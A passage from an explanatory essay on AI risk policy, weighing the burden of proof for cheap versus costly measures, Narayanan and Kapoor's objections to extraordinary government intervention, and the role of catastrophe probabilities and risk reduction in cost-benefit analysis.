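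The burden of proof hardly matters for inexpensive measures. Cosmos Institute notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches, favor cheap steps that are easy to undo, and decide in advance which observed harms would justify further action. Karger suspects that experts and superforecasters whose risk estimates differ by a factor of ten would agree on many policies, perhaps including liability rules for AI companies.

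The dispute is hardest to avoid when a measure would impose heavy burdens. In an essay announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against such measures. The commentator Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with it, summarizes three of the essay's objections: extraordinary interventions tend to restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, they limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and they bypass the normal processes of government. Requiring demonstrated harm works well for dangers that start small, but for extinction it would rule out acting in time unless smaller accidents came first. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2024 that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

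Cost-benefit analysis still depends heavily on the disputed probability of catastrophe. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that multiplying a guess in this way would justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development.

The calculation also needs to include how much a policy would reduce the risk, which a forecast of catastrophe doesn't supply. Another reader of their 2024 essay illustrated this with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but canceling the deflection program for that reason would be a mistake. Researchers can at least calculate what the asteroid risk would be if nobody acted. It isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable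 so they can sell them.
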